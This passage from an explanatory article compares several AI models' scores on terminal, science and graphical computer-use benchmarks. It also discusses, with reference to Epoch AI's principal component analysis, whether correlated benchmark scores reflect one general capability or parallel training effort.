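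At launch, Claude Opus 5 did best with 30.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (22.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (21.4%). Every model that took both tests scored at least ten points lower than on Terminal-Bench 3.0. This does not show that agents are worse at science than at other terminal work, because the reviewers chose tasks that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found hard. Newer models soon did much better, as the results in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* show. Here they are beside the same models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0:

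| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 68.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.3% | 3.3% |

The two lists share 14 models and rank them very similarly, with a Spearman's coefficient of 0.88 (95% interval about 0.65 to 0.96). Some of this agreement arises because both tests take place in a terminal. But TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0 also share a format, and their correlation was much weaker, although that estimate is very uncertain.

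Models that rank close together on Terminal-Bench 4.0 can still differ widely on the science test. Fable 5.1 and Astra are almost level on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Astra is 28 points ahead in science, too large a gap to be due to chance. Astra leads in all five fields, by 21 points in the life sciences and 39 in mathematics, so the gap does not come from one weak subject for Fable 5.1. GLM-5.3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scores little more than a third as much as Sol in science.

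Terminal-Bench 2.1, an easier version of the benchmark, predicts skill at other work even less well. In Vals AI's results, Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within two points of one another on it, yet Sol solved a third as many science tasks as Astra.

### Work on a graphical screen

A test without typed commands would be a fairer check of whether skill in the shell carries over to other work. OSWorld 2.0 comes closer to such a test. It has 108 long jobs for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent typically looks at a picture of the screen, decides where to click or what to type, and looks again. It has to plan and correct mistakes as in a shell, but it also has to read images and hit small targets with the pointer.

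In Snorkel AI's summary of the graphical test results, Claude Opus 5 leads with 44.3%, five points ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same two models scored 53.9% and 14.5%, a gap of 39 points. A buyer who saw only the terminal scores would have badly underestimated how well Muse Spark does on the graphical test.

Two models are too few to show how the tests relate in general, and the summary lists only the top three entries. GPT-6 Astra is not among them, although OpenAI describes it as the state of the art in computer use, so it may not have been tested. Results for other kinds of work are just as incomplete, and they are mixed. In October, the top three models on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, were Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6 Sol, which all did well on Terminal-Bench 4.0. However, Grok 4.7 scored higher than Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 4.0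 (37.6% to 20.3%) but lower on a test of financial work (20.2% to 25.1%).

### What a common factor in scores proves

Statistical studies of many benchmarks avoid the problem of relying on two or three examples. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, uses principal component analysis. This method looks for a single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible:

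```
score of model i on benchmark j ≈ wⱼ × gᵢ + remainder
```

Here gᵢ is the model's general factor, and wⱼ is how strongly benchmark j depends on it. Epoch AI found that the first such factor accounts for about half of the variation, and that all the main benchmarks, including tests of maths, science and programming, depend on it positively. If every benchmark counted equally, a typical one would correlate with the factor at about 0.7 (the square root of one half). In a separate comparison, it found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

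A second, much weaker factor explains some of the remaining variation. It separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are good at maths and at interpreting images and video. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Graphical computer use groups with other agent work, which suggests that it depends on acting over many steps as well as on interpreting images. The contrast with maths may since have weakened, because mathematics is now Opus 5.5's best field on Terminal-Bench-Science, at 76.5%.

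A common factor could have two causes. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Scores on different benchmarks rise together in both cases.

A simple model shows how strong the contingent effect can be. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both at the same steady rate. Let t be a model's release date, and let a and b be unrelated differences between models, each with a variance of 1:

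```
skill A = t + a
skill B = t + b
correlation = Var(t) / (Var(t) + 1)
```

The correlation is 0.8 if the models' release dates are spread out enough for Var(t) to be 4, and zero if the models were all released on the same day. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures, since some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025. The 14 models on both terminal lists all came out within four months, so release dates explain less of their 0.88 correlation. But they range from small, cheap models to the largest available, and larger models tend to be better at most things.

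A wide range of abilities is not evidence of a common underlying factor either, because a model that can run a server, prove a theorem and draft a lease might have learned each skill separately. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of them.

The cause of the correlation may not matter much to someone choosing between general-purpose models. If developers keep training on both terminals and accounting, a model that is good at one will usually be good at the other. The cause does matter for specialised models like T1, and for work that developers have not trained for. If the skills go together only because developers train for both, a high terminal score would be a poor guide in either case. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the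 common factor still predicts their scores, but outsiders seldom know what a model has seen in training, so they can't easily tell what counts as unusual.
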